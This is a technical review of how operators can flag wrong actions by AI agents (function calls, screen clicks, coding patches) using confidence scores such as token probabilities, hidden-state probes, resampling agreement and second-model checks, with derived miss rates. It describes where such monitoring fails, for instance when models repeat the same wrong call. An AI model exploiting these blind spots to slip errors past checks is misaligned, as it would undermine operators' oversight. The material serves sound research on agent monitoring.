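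So the product of probabilities is overconfident for these Llama models, whereas it was underconfident in the tests by Ye and colleagues. The models, the tools and the rules for a correct call all differ between the two, and a threshold that works in one setting could fail badly in the other. When Subramani and colleagues recalibrated the confidence scores on separate data, the agents scored exactly 0 in the high-risk setting, probably because hardly any call still reached 0.9. This avoids the losses but leaves the operator to check almost every call.

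### Scores from inside the model

A language model computes its output probabilities through a series of layers. Each layer produces a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers, for every token. These hidden states may contain signs of an error that the final probabilities don't show.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, used hidden states to look for wrong tool choices. For each tool, they averaged the hidden states from example requests that need it. For a new request, they took the hidden state just before the model writes the tool's name and compared it with these averages. The confidence score is the gap between the similarities to the two closest averages, and a small gap means the choice is doubtful.

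They tested it on 500 leaderboard requests per model. An error is a parseable call that names the wrong tool, whatever its arguments. They report the share of errors caught at four quotas, and M is the remainder:

| Model | Errors | M at 10% checked | M at 20% | M at 30% | M at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 20 | 75% | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13 | 54% | 46% | 31% | 15% |
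| Qwen 3 4B | 61 | 85% | 79% | 57% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 75% | 75% | 31% | 0% |
| All four (derived) | 110 | 78% | 72% | 45% | 23% |
| Random checking | | 90% | 80% | 70% | 50% |

The figures for single models are imprecise because there are so few errors. The 31% for Llama is 5 errors out of 16, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 56%. More than half of the errors in the combined row come from Qwen, the model where the score works worst.

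The probability of the tool name the model wrote detects these errors less well than the gap does. Its AUROC ranges from 0.48 to 0.67, and on Gemma 3 4B it is no better than chance. Token probabilities can still do well if the operator computes them for the full name of every available tool and takes the margin between the top two. That margin has an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.88 on three of the models and 0.54 on Qwen, and Wu and colleagues found no clear difference between it and the gap. Computing the margin takes more than twice as long as processing the prompt, while computing the gap takes under a tenth of a millisecond.

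A probe is a small classifier trained on labeled examples to predict errors from a model's hidden states. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy of up to 86.4% with this approach. Accuracy alone doesn't determine M, because if 14% of calls are wrong, a detector that never flags a call is 86% accurate but misses every error.

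Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, extended the approach to 18 open-weight models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, with 750 leaderboard requests each. They dropped the models that were wrong too often, trained probes on 70% of the requests and tested them on the rest. Most probes had an AUROC above 0.80, and AUROC was roughly 0.06 higher for 70-billion-parameter models than for models of about 8 billion. Probes on middle and late layers worked best.

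When set to catch 90% of errors, and so miss 10% (M), the probes wrongly flagged about 34% of correct calls from the 70-billion-parameter models and 50–60% from the smaller ones. At these models' error rates, the operator would have to check about 40% of all calls from the large models and 56–64% from the small ones. Under the bell-curve assumption, a 30% quota would give an M of roughly 17% for the large models and 33% for the small ones.

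The second figure is only somewhat lower than the 39% for the best token score in the tests by Ye and colleagues, and the comparison favors the probes because Yeats and colleagues count unparseable output as an error. Ordinary software already catches such output, and it can also catch arguments of the wrong type. The hardest errors for software to catch are plausible but wrong values of the right type, such as a valid date that isn't the one the user asked for. These are the largest group of errors for most of the models, and nearly half of all errors for the most accurate one.

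The 17% for large models is more encouraging, but each of those tests contained only about 25 errors, and reading a model's hidden states requires access to its weights. Many agents run on large closed models, which don't expose their token probabilities either. When Zhao and colleagues resampled calls from one family of these models, 94–96% were identical.

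## Agents that repeat the same call when resampled

Sampling agreement can be used with closed models, but it measures doubt by how much a model's output varies, and some models' output hardly varies when resampled. Zhao and colleagues tested five unnamed agent models and treated the models' token probabilities as unavailable. A1 and A2 are two sizes of one closed frontier family, B is a frontier open-weight model, and C-120b and C-20b belong to a second open-weight family.

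The agreement test used xLAM, a set of machine-generated function-calling problems with known answers. Each step is one call, which fails if it doesn't match the known answer. Zhao and colleagues evaluated the call the model wrote at temperature 0, with no deliberate randomness. They then drew five more samples at temperature 0.8 and measured agreement as the share that made the most common call. In Family A, 94–96% of resampled calls were identical.

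### Why agreement can't flag a repeated mistake

The flight agent searches for Sunday when the customer asked for Saturday. If the model gives the Sunday search a probability of 0.99 and the Saturday search 0.01, there is a 95% chance (0.99⁵) that all five samples search for Sunday. Agreement is then 5/5, the highest possible score, so a check that flags scores below a threshold misses the error even when the threshold is 1.0. A threshold above 1.0 would flag every step, including the agent's correct lookup of the booking, which also scores 5/5.

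More samples wouldn't help much. With 20 samples, at least one Saturday search appears 18% of the time, but a correct call with a probability of 0.99 also produces at least one different call 18% of the time.

*A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains this repetition in terms of entropy. The probability that two samples match is the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible outputs, which is at least e^(−H), where H is the entropy of the output distribution. A model with low entropy is therefore likely to repeat itself, whether it is right or wrong. The paper attributes low entropy to reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards successful outputs.

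### The miss rate of agreement

On the calls of family A, agreement had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.62. Zhao and colleagues don't report a miss rate for it, but their other figures nearly determine one. About 95% of the problems had five identical samples, so the score has in effect two values, "unanimous" and "not unanimous". A tied pair counts as half in the AUROC, as in the formula that Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, uses. If w is the share of wrong calls with any disagreement and f the same share for correct calls, then:

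AUROC ≈ ½ + (w − f)/2

An AUROC of 0.57 means that the share of wrong calls that show disagreement across resamples is 14 percentage points higher than the share of correct calls that do. An AUROC of 0.62 means that it is 24 points higher. Only about 5% of all problems show any disagreement, so the share for correct calls is between 0 and 5%. The share for wrong calls is therefore 14–19% at an AUROC of 0.57 and 24–29% at 0.62. A trigger that fires on any disagreement misses 81–86% of the wrong calls in the first case and 71–76% in the second. A trigger that requires more disagreement misses at least as many.

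Checking the 5% of calls where resamples disagree misses 76–84% of errors, compared with 95% for checking 5% at random. Disagreement is a good sign of an error, but it is rare. How agreement compares with a second model's likelihood score, which had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.77 on the same family, depends on how many calls the operator can check. If 20% of calls are wrong, then under the bell-curve assumption a score with an AUROC of 0.75 misses about 85% of errors when the operator checks 5% of calls and about 42% when the operator checks 30%. Agreement misses 56–62% at 30%, because after the first 5% the operator can only pick at random among unanimous calls. The second model's likelihood still had an AUROC of 0.72 among those calls.

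Other experiments also found little variation between samples. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* tested GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, as an airline's customer-service agent, resampling the next action five times at each of 647 decision points while keeping the conversation fixed. Mean agreement between samples was 0.91 to 0.94. Agreement predicted whether the whole task succeeded with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.59, but task success is a looser target than whether the step was right.

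Sethi instead reworded the prompt three times and counted how many rewordings reproduced the original answer. The trigger fired if fewer than half did. On 60 arithmetic problems it never fired, so it caught none of the wrong first answers. In a simulated house where the agent moves and handles objects, it fired on 1.3–4.3% of decisions.

### Models that vary more

Agreement worked well in family C, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.81 on xLAM. None of the second model's scores, alone or combined, clearly beat it there. Across the five models, the AUROC of agreement fell almost in a straight line as unanimity rose (a correlation of −0.96, though from only five points). Before relying on agreement, an operator should measure unanimity by resampling a few hundred past calls, which requires no labels.

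The same pattern appears in question answering, where the miss rate is easier to calculate. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on graduate-level science questions with four options. GPT-4.1 reached agreement of 0.8 or more on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Its overall error rate was 52%, so a threshold of 0.8 would miss 0.77 × 0.48 / 0.52, or 71%, of its errors. That is only slightly better than checking the same number of questions at random, which would miss 77%. GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate but varied more, and the same threshold would miss 47% of its errors, compared with 62% for random checking.

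This problem may grow as models improve. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if all of 15 samples repeat the same wrong answer. On science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones. The self-consistent share of errors therefore goes up with size, and so does the share that agreement can't detect. (Search agents repeat wrong answers too, as Mehta (2026) found in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*.)

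### Scoring the call with a second model

A second model can give a low probability to a call that the agent would repeat every time. Gorbett and Jana (2026) make this case for question answering in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the probability that the second model gave the first model's answer predicted whether the answer was correct with a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy.

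Zhao and colleagues mostly used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B as the second model. They compared the three scores introduced in the first section: the likelihood the model assigns to the argument values, that likelihood minus the likelihood it assigns without seeing the request, and the probability it assigns to "yes" when asked whether the call is correct.

Suppose a customer asks for business class in seat 31F, and the agent books economy in seat 31F. Given the request, the second model might assign both "economy" and "31F" a probability of 0.30, so likelihood alone doesn't show which one is wrong. Without the request, it might assign "economy" 0.85 and "31F" 0.005. Subtracting the log-probability without the request from the log-probability with it gives −1.0 for "economy" and +4.1 for "31F", so the wrong value has the lower score.

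Which score works best depends on where the error is. These are AUROCs for four of the tests:

| Test | Typical error | "Yes" probability | Likelihood of argument values | Agent's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (programs that operate apps) | Whole action | 0.89 | not applicable | 0.79 |
| Function-calling leaderboard, basic turns | Whole action | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| NESTFUL (calls that use earlier results) | Argument values | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
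| Leaderboard, required value withheld | Argument values | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The yes/no question detects actions that are wrong as a whole, but it performs close to chance when the customer never supplied a required value. On NESTFUL, the share of literal values that were right had a rank correlation of 0.41 with the likelihood of the argument values and 0.02 with the "yes" probability. Neither measure is ideal for detecting calls to the wrong function. For those, Zhao and colleagues measured how strongly the second model preferred the chosen function to four alternatives, and got an AUROC of 0.68.

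An operator usually doesn't know which kind of error to expect, so averaging the ranks from the yes/no question and the argument likelihood is a reasonable default. Across six tests, the average was never more than 0.02 AUROC below the best available score, while each score alone was at least 0.17 below it in its worst test.

In the table, the agent's stated confidence is often not far behind the second model's "yes" probability, but it did much worse on hard programming problems. For 139 solutions that A1 wrote to problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.598, compared with 0.825 for the second model. Under the bell-curve assumption, a trigger that flags 10% of the correct solutions would miss about 82% of the incorrect ones if it used stated confidence and 48% if it used the second model. The second model was a large one, so this result doesn't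 show that a cheap checker would do as well. At the other extreme, A2's stated confidence on its AppWorld programs had an AUROC of 0.914, nearly the same as the second model's 0.919.

Part of the advantage comes from reading the model's probability instead of asking it to state a number. When Zhao and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to state its confidence in the agent's action from 0 to 100, the AUROC on five of six datasets was 0.09 to 0.18 lower than when they read the same model's probability of "yes".

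Agreement on code depends heavily on what counts as the same answer. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.64 when Zhao and colleagues compared the text of sampled programs, and 0.72 to 0.84 when they grouped the programs by their behavior on the public tests. An operator can group programs this way only if tests exist and the programs are safe to run.

### Accuracy and missed errors at 50% coverage

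Zhao and colleagues also report accuracy before and after a system accepts the half of the calls that the second model scores highest. These two figures are enough to derive the miss rate. Random checking would miss 50% of the wrong calls in every row.

| Test | Errors | Accuracy, all | Accuracy, accepted half | Miss rate (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function-calling leaderboard | Natural | 69.2% | 74.3% | 42% |
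| xLAM | Natural | 36.7% | 52.4% | 38% |
| tau2-bench, whole trajectories | Natural | 77.2% | 86.7% | 29% |
| xLAM | Injected | 54.2% | 84.3% | 17% |
| NESTFUL | Injected | 61.3% | 83.2% | 22% |

On the leaderboard, the system checks half of the cases and still misses 42% of the errors, which is a poor result for that much checking. The miss rate is similar for the natural xLAM errors, but there even a perfect system would miss 21%, because the agent was wrong on 63% of the calls and only half of them are checked. The tau2-bench row counts failed customer-service tasks rather than failing steps, and it is based on 34 failures, of which 10 got through.

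Zhao and colleagues created the injected errors by corrupting exactly one call in each trajectory. Accuracy gains are 22 to 30 percentage points for these errors, compared with 5 to 16 for natural errors. The likely reason is that an artificial corruption is improbable under any language model, while a natural error was probable enough for a language model to generate it. The subsets also differ, so the two xLAM rows aren't a controlled comparison. The natural rows are the relevant ones for estimating how many of an agent's own mistakes would pass.

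### Where the second model fails

The second model can only judge an action from the call itself, the request and the tool definitions. If an agent books a flight that the airline has canceled, and nothing in the context mentions the cancellation, the call looks correct to both models. Scoring individual calls also can't reveal an action that the agent left out. Zhao and colleagues describe such omissions as the main kind of failure on tau2-bench, which has no labels for whether each call is correct.

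The likelihood score can also be higher for wrong calls than for correct ones. If the right call needs an unusual value and the agent fills in a common default, the second model may find the wrong call more likely. When errors tend to score higher than correct calls, the trigger does worse than random checking. With an AUROC of 0.40, for example, a trigger that flags 10% of the correct calls misses about 95% of the wrong ones under the bell-curve assumption. Zhao and colleagues therefore use labeled examples to determine, for each kind of task, whether a high likelihood should count for or against a call. An operator who copies that setting from one kind of task to another may check the calls that are less likely to be wrong.

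A second model also helps less if it makes the same mistakes, and the evidence on how often this happens is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that a larger Llama model made the same self-consistent errors on only 9.6% of the questions where a Qwen model made them. But Ding found that when GPT-4.1 and one of Anthropic's smaller Claude models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about two-thirds of the time, compared with roughly a third expected by chance. There were only 14 or 15 such questions per pair, and some may have had a wrong answer key. The measures also differ, because Ding's figure leaves out every question that the second model got right.

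Likelihood works less well for judging a long run from its last action. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) had a second model score the final action of agents running on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. The average probability per token had an AUROC of 0.47 for predicting success on software repairs, 0.61 on office workflows and 0.46 on tasks that require long sequences of specialized skills. The agent may have made its mistake many steps earlier, and its final action can be ordinary.

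## Clicks on a computer screen

Some agents use ordinary software by clicking on the screen. The model receives a screenshot and an instruction, and writes the position to click as text, for example x=502, y=318. An operator who can read the token probabilities can therefore see how unsure the model was about each digit. *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) turns this uncertainty into a confidence score called place-aware coordinate entropy (PACE).

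The tests used two public benchmarks. ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,581 requests from 23 professional programs, such as Photoshop and AutoCAD, with crowded screens and small targets. ScreenSpot-v2 has 1,272 requests from consumer phone, web and desktop interfaces. Each request describes one element on one screenshot. A step here is a single click, and it fails if it lands outside the box that annotators drew around that element. These benchmarks don't test whether the agent can decide what to click next, which it also has to do in a full task.

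### Weighting each digit by its place value

The main models in the study write each click coordinate as three digits on a fixed grid. An error of one in the hundreds digit moves the click 100 units and can put it on a different element, while the same error in the units digit moves it one unit and usually leaves it inside the target's box. PACE computes the entropy at each digit and averages the three values with weights of 100, 10 and 1, so the hundreds digit gets 90% of the weight. The confidence score is the negative of this average and, like other token-probability scores, needs no extra model calls.

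Li, Wu and Meng illustrate this with one correct click and one wrong click in the statistics program Stata, both made by EvoCUA-8B, an open-weight agent model with 8 billion parameters. When the model judged its own answers, P(True) was 0.98 for both clicks.

| | Correct click | Wrong click |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, hundreds digit | 0.19 | 2.06 |
| Entropy, tens digit (derived) | 1.75 | 0.43 |
| Entropy, units digit | 2.29 | 0.27 |
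| Plain average | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| Weighted average | 0.35 | 1.90 |
| P(True) | 0.98 | 0.98 |

For the correct click, the model was almost sure of the hundreds digit and had practically no preference among the ten possible units digits. For the wrong click, it was the other way round. The plain average makes the correct click look more doubtful. The weighted average is (100 × 0.19 + 10 × 1.75 + 2.29) / 111 = 0.35 for the correct click and 1.90 for the wrong one, so PACE correctly rates the wrong click as more uncertain. A trigger that used P(True) with a threshold of 0.95 would run both clicks.

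### Miss rates for EvoCUA-8B

Li, Wu and Meng report what share of EvoCUA-8B's wrong clicks a system stops when it withholds a fixed share of all clicks, starting with the least confident. The miss rate M is the remainder:

| Benchmark | Clicks checked | M, PACE | M, plain average | Chance | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 30% | 43.9% | 44.1% | 70% | 33% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 50% | 21.4% | 22.1% | 50% | 0% |
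| ScreenSpot-v2 | 10% | 63.3% | 70.9% | 90% | 0% |
| ScreenSpot-v2 | 30% | 27.8% | 40.5% | 70% | 0% |

The floor is the lowest M that a perfect score could reach with that many checks, assuming error rates of 45% on ScreenSpot-Pro and 9% on ScreenSpot-v2.

With 30% of clicks checked on ScreenSpot-Pro, PACE achieves about 70% of the possible improvement over chance, so much of the 43.9% is due to the large number of errors. On ScreenSpot-v2, checking 10% of clicks is enough to cover every wrong click, but almost two-thirds of the wrong clicks still run. The ScreenSpot-v2 row is probably the better guide to current models. *GroundCascade* (Phoulady and Ahmady Phoulady, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets 92.7% of ScreenSpot-Pro right, so its error rate there is close to EvoCUA-8B's on the easier ScreenSpot-v2.

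The ScreenSpot-v2 figures are based on few errors. All four percentages are consistent with a total of 79 wrong clicks. If so, PACE misses 50 of them at 10% and 22 at 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals for M are about 52–73% and 19–39%.

### Two accuracies for one model

The lowest possible miss rate on ScreenSpot-Pro depends on the error rate, and the paper's figures for the error rate are inconsistent. A table comparing accuracy with average token probability lists EvoCUA-8B's accuracy as 35.2%. If 64.8% of clicks were wrong, withholding 30% of clicks could stop at most 46% of the wrong ones (0.30 / 0.648), but the paper reports 56.1%. Withholding half could stop at most 77.2%, but the paper reports 78.6%. The reported miss rates therefore can't come from a set of clicks with 35.2% accuracy.

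Other numbers in the paper point to an accuracy of about 55%. Li, Wu and Meng report that a perfect ordering would achieve an accuracy of 0.879, averaged over all coverage levels. For a model with accuracy A, this average is about A × (1 − ln A), which equals 0.879 when A is 0.55. They also report that 81.0% of the more confident half of the clicks are correct. Combined with an M of 21.4%, this gives an error rate of 0.5 × 0.19 / 0.214, or 44%, which is an accuracy of 56%.

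The paper doesn't explain the gap, but a likely reason is that the three-digit analysis covers only some of the requests. It includes a response only if both coordinates consist of exactly three single-digit tokens, and one caption mentions a "coordinate-output subset". The 97.7% accuracy among the most confident 5% of clicks also suggests a subset. If all 1,581 requests were included, that 5% would be 79 clicks, and no whole number out of 79 gives 97.7%. However, 43 out of 44 does, which would mean that the set contained about 880 clicks. The ScreenSpot-v2 results also suggest a subset, since a 9% error rate on all 1,272 requests would produce 114 wrong clicks, not 79.

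If this reconstruction is right, EvoCUA-8B got about 10% of the other 700 ScreenSpot-Pro requests right, and the miss rates leave out most of its failures. Software stops any response without a usable position, as it stops unparseable function calls. The omission matters more if the responses gave a position in some other format, because they would produce clicks and PACE couldn't weight their digits in the same way.

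Published figures differ even on the model's overall accuracy. *EvoCUA* (2026), by the model's developers, reports 45.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro and 85.2% on ScreenSpot-v2, whereas Li, Wu and Meng measured 35.2% and 91.0%.

### Clicks outside the box that still work

Some clicks that count as wrong do what the user asked. For example, a shop page may link a product's photograph and its title to the same page, while the annotators' box marking the correct target covers only one. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Click, Wrong Box*, examined 360 cases from ScreenSpot-v2 in which a click by one of 11 models fell outside the box. Of the cases they could decide, 6.4% would have had the intended effect. The share was 14.4% on web pages and about 1% on phones and desktops. For the three strongest models, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters, it was 20.6%.

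EvoCUA-8B wasn't one of the 11 models, but it is of similar size and accuracy. Suppose a fifth of its 79 wrong clicks on ScreenSpot-v2, or 16, were fine. If all 16 were among the 22 that pass when the system checks 30%, M would be 6/63, or 10%, instead of 28%. If none of them were, M would be 22/63, or 35%. Either is possible, because a model might click on the title with high confidence, or it might split its probability between the title and the photograph, which would give high entropy in the hundreds digit even though both clicks would work. ScreenSpot-Pro covers desktop software, so this problem is probably much smaller there.

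### Other scores for the same model

Li, Wu and Meng compared PACE with 12 other scores. The table shows some of the AUROCs for EvoCUA-8B on ScreenSpot-Pro, along with a rough estimate of M based on the bell-curve assumption, an error rate of 45% and 30% of clicks checked. The estimate for PACE is 44%, which matches the reported result.

| Confidence score | AUROC | Rough miss rate at 30% (derived) |
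|---|---|---|
| PACE | 0.857 | 44% |
| Plain average of digit entropies | 0.847 | 45% |
| Entropy of the whole response | 0.763 | 51% |
| Entropy of ten sampled clicks | 0.724 | 54% |
| P(True) | 0.435 | 74% |
| Stated rating from 1 to 10 | 0.395 | 77% |

Most of PACE's lead over whole-response entropy comes from using only the coordinates. The reasoning and formatting in the rest of the response can vary without moving the click, just as the quotation marks in a function call can vary without changing what the call does. Weighting the digits adds only 0.010 here, which could be noise, but it adds 0.065 on ScreenSpot-v2.

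P(True) and the stated rating do worse than random checking, which would miss 70%. P(True) was probably tested on a set with a smaller share of correct clicks, although Li, Wu and Meng write that all scores rate the same clicks. Its accuracy averaged over all coverage levels is 0.365, but a score with an AUROC of 0.435 should get about 0.50 on a set where 55% of clicks are correct. The gap between 0.435 and 0.857 may therefore partly reflect a difference in the clicks tested.

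P(True) also works much better on the other two main models, with AUROCs of 0.760 and 0.736, compared with 0.790 and 0.900 for PACE. The stated rating has an AUROC below 0.5 on all three models. So an operator can't assume that a score that works for one model will work for another. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) provides a benchmark with 27 scores for examining this question.

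*SafeGround* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2026) samples ten clicks for each request and measures how widely they scatter across the screen. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the AUROC of its combined uncertainty score ranges from 0.63 to 0.82 across six models. It sets an uncertainty threshold for executing clicks so that, with 95% confidence, the error rate among executed clicks stays below a chosen limit. For GTA1-7B, the model with the lowest AUROC, no threshold could meet a limit of 42%, because too many wrong clicks had low uncertainty.

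A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a low miss rate either. PACE's best AUROC on ScreenSpot-Pro is 0.900, for UGround-V1-7B. This model is wrong on about 75% of the scored clicks, by the same calculation as for EvoCUA-8B. When the system checks half of its clicks, M is about 35%, just above the floor of 34%.

MAI-UI-8B, by contrast, gets 94.5% of the requests in ScreenSpot-v2 right, but PACE has an AUROC of only 0.596. Under the bell-curve assumption, checking the 10% of clicks with the lowest confidence would miss about 83% of the errors, compared with 90% for random checking. The model makes few errors on simple interfaces, and it mostly makes them when it has high confidence in the digits it outputs.

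Near misses are harder to detect than distant ones. On ScreenSpot-Pro, PACE's AUROC across the three models is 0.71 to 0.79 for wrong clicks within 50 pixels of the target and 0.88 to 0.95 for those at least 150 pixels away. A model that confuses two adjacent buttons may have high confidence in the hundreds digit of both coordinates, and PACE gives the remaining digits only 10% of the weight. The plain average detects near misses better than PACE does on two of the three models.

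### Training a model to state its confidence

Stated confidence might be more useful if models were trained to give it. In *HyperClick*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL to write a confidence from 0 to 1 after each click. One reward is for clicking inside the box. Another is 1 − (stated confidence − target)², where the target is 1 at the center of the box, 0.61 halfway from the center to the middle of a side, 0.14 at the middle of a side, and 0 anywhere outside the box. When a click is likely to miss, the model gets the most reward by stating a low number.

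The results on ScreenSpot-Pro include the accuracy among clicks whose stated confidence reaches a threshold:

| Model | Accuracy, all clicks | Confidence of at least 0.5 | At least 0.9 | At least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 22.5% | 24.9% | 24.8% | 24.7% |
| HyperClick-7B | 48.2% | 61.3% | 71.2% | 78.7% |
| HyperClick-3B | 41.3% | 70.6% | 78.0% | 78.0% |

Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model was wrong on 75.3% of clicks where its confidence was at least 0.95, and after training it was wrong on 21.3% of such clicks. Part of this improvement came from more accurate clicking, since the error rate across all clicks also fell, from 77.5% to 51.8%.

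Zhang, Fu and colleagues don't report how many clicks reach each threshold, so M can't be calculated. The ratio of M to its chance level still can, because M = c × r / e and the chance level is c, which makes the ratio r / e. Before training, the ratio was 0.753 / 0.775, or 0.97, so a trigger at 0.95 missed nearly as many errors as random checking. After training, it was 0.213 / 0.518, or 0.41.

M also has an upper limit. Only 48.2% of HyperClick-7B's clicks are correct, and 78.7% of those above the threshold are, so at most 61% of all clicks can be above it. M is then at most 0.61 × 0.213 / 0.518, or 25%. But the system has to check the remaining clicks, which are at least 39% of the total. Many of these are probably correct, because the training target rewards high confidence only near the center of the box. A click that is certain to land halfway between the center and the side is certain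 to be correct, but its target confidence is only 0.61. An operator who wants a probability of success would have to recalibrate the confidence score.

### Agreement between two views of the screen

Phoulady and Ahmady Phoulady use a check that needs neither probabilities nor special training. The model predicts a click from the full screenshot and then again from an enlarged crop around its first prediction. If the two positions differ by at most 1% of the screen's width and height, the system accepts the second one. Otherwise, it consults another model. They report the counts directly:

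| Benchmark | Wrong clicks | Clicks checked | Wrong clicks missed | Miss rate | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 274 of 1,581 | 390 | 117 | 43% | 75% |
| OSWorld-G-Refined | 71 of 510 | 97 | 29 | 41% | 81% |
| UI-Vision | 1,662 of 5,479 | 1,728 | 624 | 38% | 68% |

(OSWorld-G-Refined and UI-Vision are desktop benchmarks with the same kind of request.)

The models here are newer and larger, with 27 or 32 billion parameters. Each row has more checks than errors, so the floor is zero, and every miss is a wrong click on which the predictions from both views agree. On ScreenSpot-Pro, both predictions were wrong in 113 of the 117 missed cases. In 43 of them, the crop didn't contain any part of the target. The model had looked in the wrong part of the screen, and the enlarged view showed only wrong elements, so it chose nearly the same spot again. This resembles the agents that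 repeat a wrong function call when resampled, except that here cropping removed the evidence that could have changed the answer.

After the full procedure, 232 clicks on ScreenSpot-Pro were still wrong. The trigger had missed 117 of these, so they never reached the other model. Comparing the first model's click with the other model's would detect errors better than using the two views, with an AUROC of 0.807 compared with 0.718. But the system would then have to run the other model on every request, which the trigger is meant to avoid.

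## Coding agents' estimates of their own success

A function call or a click can be right or wrong by itself. A coding agent, however, reads files, runs commands and edits code for dozens of steps before it hands over a patch (a set of changes to a program), which the operator must then accept or review. In many studies, coding agents therefore give one confidence score for the whole task.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) collected such scores on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. The changes average 107 lines across about four files. An agent fails a task if its patch doesn't pass the benchmark's tests. The three models solved 22–35% of the tasks. Their developers have since replaced all three models.

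One instance of each model did the work, and another instance of the same model estimated the probability of success. The estimator could read the project's files but not the test results. Before the work, it had only the task description and the original code. During the work, it also saw the run so far. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch and got instructions either to judge whether the patch was correct (standard review) or to look for flaws first (bug-finding review).

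### Estimates of 0.7 or higher on failing tasks

Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates on failing tasks were 0.7 or higher. The share was 72% for the standard review and 45% for the bug-finding review. By contrast, only 11% of the estimates on successful tasks were below 0.3.

These are shares of whole-task estimates, not of steps. A failing run may contain one bad edit or twenty, and an estimate of 0.85 for the finished patch doesn't show how confident the agent was in any of them. The shares are miss rates only for a trigger used to decide whether someone should review the finished patch or, for estimates made before the work, whether to start the task.

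The table shows the mean estimates, with the AUROC in brackets:

| Model | Tasks solved | Before the work | Standard review | Bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 0.70 (0.62) | 0.73 (0.58) | 0.61 (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 0.99 (0.53) | 0.77 (0.51) | 0.62 (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 0.64 (0.64) | 0.61 (0.55) | 0.47 (0.64) |

Before starting work, Gemini estimates its chance of success at 0.99 on average, so at most 4 of its 100 estimates can be below 0.7. Even if all 4 were for tasks it failed, a trigger for estimates below 0.7 would miss 74 of the 78 failures, or 95%.

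With the standard review, the trigger misses 72% of failures, but Kaddour and colleagues don't report how many successful patches also scored at least 0.7, which we need to judge that figure. The AUROC for this review averages 0.55. Under the bell-curve assumption, about 78% of successful patches would reach 0.7, and the trigger would leave 74% of all patches unchecked. Checking the same number of patches at random would miss 74% of failures, so the trigger would be barely better than chance. By the same calculation, the trigger would leave 48% of patches unchecked with the bug-finding review, where it misses 45% of failures. Most of the drop from 72% to 45% would then come from checking about twice as many patches. These figures are rough, especially because Gemini's estimates cluster near 1 instead of following a bell curve.

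The estimates made before the work had a higher AUROC than the standard review for every model, although the estimator had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the reviewer from what makes the task hard. In one task involving a web browser's dark-mode setting, the estimate before the work was 0.45 because the estimator didn't know the exact name of an internal setting. The reviewer gave 0.82 after reading a neat patch, but the patch failed.

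However, the differences between methods could be noise. For GPT, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC is 0.50 to 0.75 for estimates made before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 for the standard review. Under the bell-curve assumption, the second interval means that a trigger flagging 10% of the successful patches could miss between 71% and 92% of the failures. Of the paper's seven intervals, only the one for Claude's bug-finding review (0.51 to 0.76) is entirely above 0.5.

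Some of the patches counted as failures may be correct. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, often because the tests require details that the task description never mentions. The three models produced 216 failing patches, and the standard review gave about 155 of them (72%) a score of 0.7 or higher. If 50 of those 155 were correct, that share would fall to about 64%. But some broken tasks have tests that are too lenient and pass bad patches, which would raise that share if the reviewer also rated those patches highly.

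OpenAI reports that the share of the benchmark's public tasks solved by frontier models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Blind Spots* (2026) still found overconfidence in newer models. It asked several of them to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting, and all were overconfident on both benchmarks. On the harder one, predicted success exceeded actual success by 15 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and 41 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. A miss rate can't be calculated from these gaps alone.

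### Confidence that falls for successes and failures alike

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates when the agent was 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through its run:

| Model | Mean estimate at 25%, 50%, 75% | AUROC at 25%, 50%, 75% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.67, 0.63, 0.47 | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.87, 0.80, 0.67 | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.58, 0.37, 0.17 | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

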